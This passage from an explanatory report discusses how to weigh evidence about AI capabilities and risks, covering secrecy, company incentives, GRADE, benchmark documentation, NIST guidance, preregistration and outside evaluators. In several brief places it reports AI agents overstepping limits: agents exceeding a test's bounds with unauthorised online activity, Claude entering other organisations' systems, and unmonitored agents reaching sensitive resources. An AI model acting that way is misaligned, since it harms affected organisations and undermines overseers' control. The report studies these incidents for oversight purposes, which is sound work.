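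Outsiders can't reproduce this result, but they have other evidence that it is real. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency has the expertise to judge such a claim and would damage its reputation by endorsing a false one. Both companies also brought forward their own move to the newer standards, which takes time and money.

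The confirmation is therefore strong evidence that the weaknesses exist, even though the US government had briefed the agency and the public can't see how much checking the agency did itself. It is much weaker evidence of how serious they are. A method that cuts the computation needed for an attack by a factor of a thousand might be a major mathematical advance and still leave the attack needing far too much computation to carry out. Bloomingbit relayed a Financial Times report that the findings didn't break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance. The public can't yet tell how close the findings come to breaking anything else, or how much of the work the models did by themselves.

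### Reasons to withhold evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI had a good reason to keep their methods secret. Publishing an attack before banks and governments can replace the vulnerable algorithms would help criminals and hostile states. The same applies to details of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or how to get past a company's monitoring.

Commercial secrecy can also be a good reason to withhold information. Anthropic redacted details from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed because it thought they could help other companies go faster. A reader who worries about rapid AI progress might well agree.

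A good reason for secrecy makes it less suspicious, but readers still can't count the hidden data as support for the company's claim. If the company would withhold its data equally often whether or not the data supported the claim, the withholding has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it isn't evidence either way. Readers then have to rely on the public evidence and on the judgement of any independent people who have seen the rest.

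It therefore helps when reviewers say how much the missing material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. For its later reviews of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether any findings depended heavily on the redactions. A reader can give nearly full weight to the pilot study's public reasoning, but not to the heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's research speed.

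Anthropic has since given METR more access. 春夏冬 reports that in October Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use roughly the same internal tools as its own risk team. The METR staff can publish their analysis without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can still remove information in certain categories and makes the final decision on what belongs in them, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models are normally off limits. Anthropic explained that evaluators also work with its competitors, and that a model's design rarely matters for judging its risks.

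Anthropic compares this arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. But the law gives those examiners access, whereas Anthropic has let METR in voluntarily. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the companies they examine, yet it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work. It would prefer the money to come from a shared fund or from governments, but neither source exists yet.

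### Which way the incentives point

High scores on useful skills help a company attract customers, investors and staff. Branford and Kraft note that the companies with the most to gain from claims of human-like reasoning are also those that know most about their models. This is a reason to look for evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the claims false.

The incentives are less clear for dangerous abilities. A high score can bring regulation, extra safeguards and a delayed release, but it can also advertise how powerful a model is. The incentives are similarly mixed for the speed of Anthropic's research. METR's assessment came out while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani reported. Rapid progress might attract investors, but it could also alarm regulators and cross the company's own safety threshold. Readers can't assume that such a figure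 is too high or too low.

Companies sometimes report things that make them look bad. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the use of its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and revised its previous assessment of chemical and biological risks because of it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other lapses he found in the company's report, including training a model directly on misaligned behaviour and letting unmonitored agents reach sensitive resources.

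When a company reports something against its own interest, the report is usually strong evidence that it happened. Suppose a company would disclose a lapse 30% of the time if one had happened, and would mistakenly report one 1% of the time if none had. A disclosure is then 30 times as likely if there was a lapse as if there wasn't. Silence is much weaker evidence that there was no lapse, because it would occur 70% of the time if there had been one and 99% of the time if there hadn't. A reader who initially thought a lapse was 50% likely should lower that only to 41%.

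Such reports are also evidence of the company's honesty, but weaker evidence if it had little choice about disclosing. Anthropic had to notify the organisations whose systems Claude had entered, and METR was about to receive the transcripts, so the fourth incident might have become public anyway. A company may also disclose small failures to gain trust. Disclosing the classifier gap is better evidence of honesty if outsiders were unlikely to discover it.

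Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a reply in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the company by pointing to costly decisions. He says Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He also cites the effort that goes into the company's long reports, and biological safeguards so strict that they block legitimate researchers and drive some customers to competitors. These decisions make it harder to believe that Anthropic's concern about risk is only marketing, though Amodei acknowledges that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each one.

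Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed decisions that seemed to put growth or influence ahead of safety. One was Anthropic's decision to tell Congress in a letter that the hacking incidents were best explained by a setup error and weren't evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The company had admitted an embarrassing fact and then offered the explanation that suited it best, so readers can give the admission a lot of weight and trust the explanation less.

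## Rules for grading, reporting and checking evidence

Doctors also have to weigh trials, patient records and company-funded studies that disagree. Many medical organisations, including the World Health Organization, use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a scheme under which reviewers must explain why they raise or lower their confidence in a body of evidence. No scheme for AI is as widely used, but researchers and government agencies have proposed rules for reporting tests, and some companies let outsiders check their work.

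### How GRADE works

Reviewers using GRADE rate the evidence on a specific question as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. "High" means they are very confident the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" means the true effect is probably quite different from it. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, while evidence from observational studies, in which researchers only record what people chose to do, usually starts at low.

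Reviewers can then lower the rating by one or two levels for each of five reasons:

- **Risk of bias:** the studies had flaws, such as people dropping out because of the treatment they got.
- **Inconsistency:** the studies disagree by more than chance would explain.
- **Indirectness:** the studies covered different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question.
- **Imprecision:** the confidence interval is so wide that its two ends would lead to different decisions.
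- **Publication bias:** other studies with disappointing results probably exist but never appeared.

Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is too large for the usual biases to explain (as a rule of thumb, if it at least doubles or halves the risk), if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the likely biases would all have hidden the effect.

Suppose the claim is that a new model doubles programmers' output, and the best evidence is a randomised trial in which 40 programmers finished 60% more tasks with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 140%.

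| Reason to lower the rating | What the reviewer finds | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Several programmers quit after chance assigned them to work without AI | Down one |
| Inconsistency | There are no other trials to compare | None |
| Indirectness | The trial used the company's previous model and counted tasks of very different sizes | Down one |
| Imprecision | The true gain could be tiny or more than a doubling | Down one |
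| Publication bias | The company announced the trial beforehand, and no others seem to be missing | None |

The rating falls from high to very low, which means this trial isn't enough to settle whether the claim is true or false. The weaker claim that AI raises output at all would be rated low, because the whole interval is above zero and imprecision no longer counts against it.

Suppose the company also reports that its programmers produce 2.5 times as much code as a year ago. This evidence is observational, so its rating starts at low. The reviewer should lower it for indirectness, because the claim is about output and the amount of code can grow without anything useful getting done. For the same reason, the size of the increase doesn't justify raising the rating to moderate.

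### Where GRADE fits AI badly

AI models change faster than trials finish. If a trial takes a year from the first participant to publication, the time horizon of the best model grows about sevenfold in that time, at METR's doubling time of 131 days. Reviewers would have to lower the rating of almost every trial for indirectness, so the ratings would distinguish less well between good trials and poor ones.

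Under GRADE, reviewers consider the direction of a bias mainly when deciding whether to raise the rating of observational evidence. A randomised trial usually loses a level for a serious flaw, whichever way the flaw biases the result. In the example, the programmers who quit probably expected the most from AI, and the older model was probably weaker, so both flaws may have made the gain look too small. A reader should note the likely direction of each flaw as well as its size. If an old model succeeds at a task, that is good evidence that its successors can do it too, but its failure is only weak evidence about them.

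GRADE is designed to rate evidence about the effects of treatments, and many claims about AI are not about treatment effects. Claude's discovery of the origin of the elliptic-curve seeds was a single case with no comparison group, so it would rate near the bottom under GRADE, even though anyone can run the generator and check the answer. GRADE also has no starting level of certainty for benchmark scores.

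Even in medicine, GRADE's ratings are a rough guide. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues (2016) compared graded estimates with later evidence and found that the grades poorly predicted which estimates would stay stable. For AI, GRADE's list of reasons for raising or lowering a rating is more useful than the final rating.

### What should accompany a score

A reader can't apply GRADE's questions to a score published without details. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues used interviews and the research literature to draw up 46 criteria for a good benchmark, then scored 24 benchmarks from 0 to 15 on each. The creators of 14 benchmarks had neither tested the same model several times nor reported any statistical uncertainty. Only three benchmarks had an easy-to-run script for replicating all the original results, while four had one for some of the results and 17 had none.

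MMLU, which companies routinely reported, had the lowest overall score at 5.5, while GPQA scored 11. The scoring scheme gives every criterion equal weight, so a benchmark's creators could improve its score by listing a contact person. It also doesn't assess construct validity, so GPQA's good score isn't evidence that the benchmark measures general graduate-level reasoning.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) describes a tool that gathers published scores and shows what information is missing from each. It covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, most often the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported a model's score on the same benchmark. The outsiders gave 16.6%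 of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none.

Some of these gaps may appear only because the tool's data sources didn't record the information. The median benchmark had three of the 28 desired documentation items (10.7%). But the tool had found a documentation record for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so a typical benchmark would have looked badly documented even if its creators had described it thoroughly elsewhere.

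Only one party had reported the score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. That party was usually an outsider rather than the model's developer. The developer was most often the only source for tests of agents, where this was true of 15.1% of pairs.

When several parties reported a score, their figures differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of cases, and in 51.9% of a narrower set of 181 comparisons between organisations. The paper's introduction mentions only the 51.9% figure. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. If a model's probabilities of answering each of 198 questions correctly were spread evenly from zero to one, two runs under identical conditions would differ by more than 5 points about 22% of the time.

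Ganhotra proposes a stricter rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score would also have to publish:

- how people reviewed the tasks, and which ones they removed
- any requirements that the tests check but the instructions leave out
- what they did to prevent or detect contamination
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the sound tasks, if some tasks are known to be faulty

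Scoring models only on a benchmark's sound tasks can change how they compare. Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are broken. Model A passes 60 of the 70 sound tasks and 10 of the broken ones, while model B passes 50 sound tasks and 20 broken ones. Both score 70% overall, but on the sound tasks A scores 86% and B scores 71%.

Ganhotra would apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for the previous model. It didn't describe the tasks or test any rival models, so nobody outside the company can tell what that gain means.

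Auditing a benchmark takes a lot of work. In OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro, five engineers examined each of 286 suspicious tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. Publishing an audit's details also helps developers train for the test. A benchmark's owner could limit this by releasing the full audit only after retiring the tasks.

### Guidance from NIST

NIST's voluntary draft guide to automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2 (January 2026), recommends that testers write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result before they choose a benchmark. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) adds that testers should report confidence intervals or standard errors, limit their claims to what the test covers, and think carefully before giving a model internet access, because it might look up the answers. According to the draft, automated benchmarks are best suited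 to stable tasks with checkable answers, and less suited to subjective work or work that people share with AI.

Researchers at Princeton University supported most of this but thought reliability needed more attention in the draft. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, which showed accuracy rising steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability barely improved. The draft treats repeated runs mainly as a way to get more precise results at extra cost, but the researchers wanted NIST to make them a basic requirement. They also wanted testers to report how severe failures were, because wrongly formatting a file and deleting a database each count as one error.

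NIST's guidance on statistics, AI 800-3, recommends a statistical model that estimates question difficulty and AI systems' ability together. NIST demonstrated this method on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. It often measures uncertainty more precisely than a simple average does, but Executive Gov notes that this depends on specifying the statistical model correctly.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's draft to help outside testers. It advises them to grade every model's answers the same way, but to let the prompts differ when measuring the best each model can do. If a program does the grading, people should check a sample of its marks. The guide also warns that testers who automate may be tempted to measure whatever a machine can score easily. It doesn't cover how to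 interpret results, and it leaves agent tests and uplift studies to other guides, although much of the evidence about dangerous abilities comes from those tests and studies.

### Announcing the plan and publishing everything

Preregistration means publishing the plan of a study, or the text of a forecast, before anyone knows the result. It prevents researchers from trying several analyses and presenting the best one as the original plan. The best-known evidence for it comes from Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), who examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials. Some of the drop may have other causes, such as better ordinary care for patients in the comparison groups.

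Preregistration is rare in AI testing. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, and the field was empty for every benchmark, though many of the tool's sources may have had nowhere to record one. Preregistration also protects less against cheating in AI testing than in medicine. A drug trial takes years, but a company can run a benchmark in an afternoon, look at the score and then "preregister" the test. An outside body can prevent this by withholding the questions until it has received the plan.

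Forecasts don't have this weakness, because they are made before anyone can see the result. The AI Security Institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest hacking test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models then solved it, and the institute could not credibly claim to have expected that.

Selective publication can affect even preregistered forecasts. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli reports that three members of the AI Futures Project ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 people who forecast AI's progress in 2025. These are good results, but they cover only staff who agreed to share their names, so readers don't know how any others did. Eli, who chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved, stayed anonymous on the leaderboard to avoid a conflict of interest.

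Publishing every result solves this problem. In the earlier example, a company compared two equally good models on 20 benchmarks and showed only the five most favourable results, for an apparent gain of 2.4 points. If it had published all 20, the average gain would probably have been within 0.9 points of zero, assuming independent errors.

The hard part of asking companies to report all their test results is deciding what "all" covers. Companies run thousands of informal tests while developing a model, and publishing every result would make the useful ones hard to find. Some results would also help attackers. A workable rule is for companies to announce a list of tests before training ends, then report a score for each one or explain why it is missing.

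### Keeping the questions secret

In July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests AI models on data their developers can't see, to guard against contamination. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that experts can submit datasets from their own fields and learn how leading models perform on them, while developers can submit models and see how they compare with others. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, and are for models that handle both images and text.

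Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Scale AI worked with NIST's AI centre to develop DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale kept the data private, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes a Scale executive who said that this lets people "trust the results". But outsiders found broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, another Scale benchmark, because they could read them. If DualChem had similar faults, only Scale and its partners could notice them.

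Wohnig and colleagues propose a compromise modelled on school exams. The organisers would test every model under the same supervised conditions, replace some questions each round and publish the old ones. Before each round they would publish a *hash* of the questions and answers, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Once the questions are public, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the organisers didn't change the answers after seeing the results.

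This system constantly needs good new questions, and each batch may be harder or easier than the last. If testers send questions to a closed model on its developer's servers, the developer may also be able to read them. The questions then stay secret only if the developer agrees not to keep them or lets the testers run the model elsewhere.

### Independent re-runs and outside evaluators

An independent re-run checks whether a score depends on who did the testing. For example, OpenAI announced a score of 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI later tested the model and got about 10%. But a re-run repeats any faults in the benchmark. Ten laboratories could have confirmed a model's score on SWE-bench Verified without noticing that some tasks were impossible.

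Repeating a test can be cheap once it exists. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on the AI Security Institute's hacking test had a median cost of $168, so 12 more runs would cost roughly $2,000. But the institute had spent five months building the simulated network. A tester also needs permission to use the model without its safeguards, which companies give to very few organisations.

Evaluators with inside access can examine evidence that re-running a test would not produce. METR's reviews of Anthropic found weaknesses that the public documents didn't reveal. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the AI centre at NIST, a US agency, test their models before release. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, often of models with reduced safeguards or none. Some of its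 testing can take place in classified settings, which protects dangerous details but means the public has to trust the government's summary.

Outside evaluators depend on companies for access, which may discourage harsh criticism. Testing can also cause harm. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes an incident in which AI agents went beyond the limits of a test run by the AI Security Institute. The institute had turned off some safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access, but had not told them exactly what they must not do online. It stopped the tests once it detected the unauthorised activity and disabled access to the models later that day.

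### A result with its conditions stated

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network. Unlike the network that Claude Mythos Preview had beaten in April, this one had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended another. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

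The institute also explained in detail how the test differed from a real attack. The table lists the conditions given in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and adds the likely effect of each.

| Condition | Effect on the result as a measure of real danger |
|---|---|
| The models' safeguards were off | Overstates what people can do with the public versions |
| No security team watched the network or responded | Overstates the danger to organisations that have a good one |
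| A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start | Overstates it, because a real attacker would first have to get in |
| Some Windows protections were off, and the software lacked recent updates | Overstates the danger to a fully protected network |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Unclear, since old systems are often easy to attack |
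| The models had no human help, and better scaffolds or bigger budgets might have improved their results | Understates what a skilled attacker could do with them |

If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the setup error can't explain why it failed while the newer models succeeded, so the test is strong evidence of a large improvement between models. The test conditions make it weaker evidence that the new models could break into a particular bank. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably defeat any well-protected organisation.

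GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, but its true success rate could still be as low as about 78%, at 95% confidence. These attempts were all on the same network, so they can't show how much its success would vary between networks. The institute plans to isolate the network more strongly and to test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

News coverage can distort even a carefully reported result. Engadget's headline gave the time as five hours, but that was the fastest of the 12 runs, and the median was 15.4 hours. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quoted the institute's explanation of the setup error in full, but described the network as "weakly defended", a phrase the institute had used for the easier network from April. The original report is a better source for the conditions of a test.

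### What companies must do and what they have promised

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, and companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The international network's guide notes that the code requires evaluations to show *internal validity* (the result reflects what the testers meant to measure, not a flaw in the test), *external validity* (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. Companies that sign the code also agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches for an evaluator and can't find one.

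These requirements cover several of the GRADE criteria, including bias and indirectness. But companies send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The code may therefore improve regulators' evidence without giving other readers much more information.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company could decide that outside testing of its next model isn't appropriate and still keep its promise,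 so a signature is little evidence that any particular test will happen.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for laws that would require leading AI companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators on their premises. He opposes a general pause. Under his proposal, though, governments could block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

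David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is partly plausible because Anthropic already publishes long risk reports and gives METR inside access, so the rules would require fewer changes from it than from some rivals. If a full assessment cost $20 million, a company earning $65 billion a year could easily afford it, but a start-up might go out of business.

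But the power to block training would also apply to Anthropic, and Amodei's reasons for supporting outside testing don't affect whether it finds problems. The details of a law would matter more than his motives. An exemption for small developers, for instance, would help protect competition.
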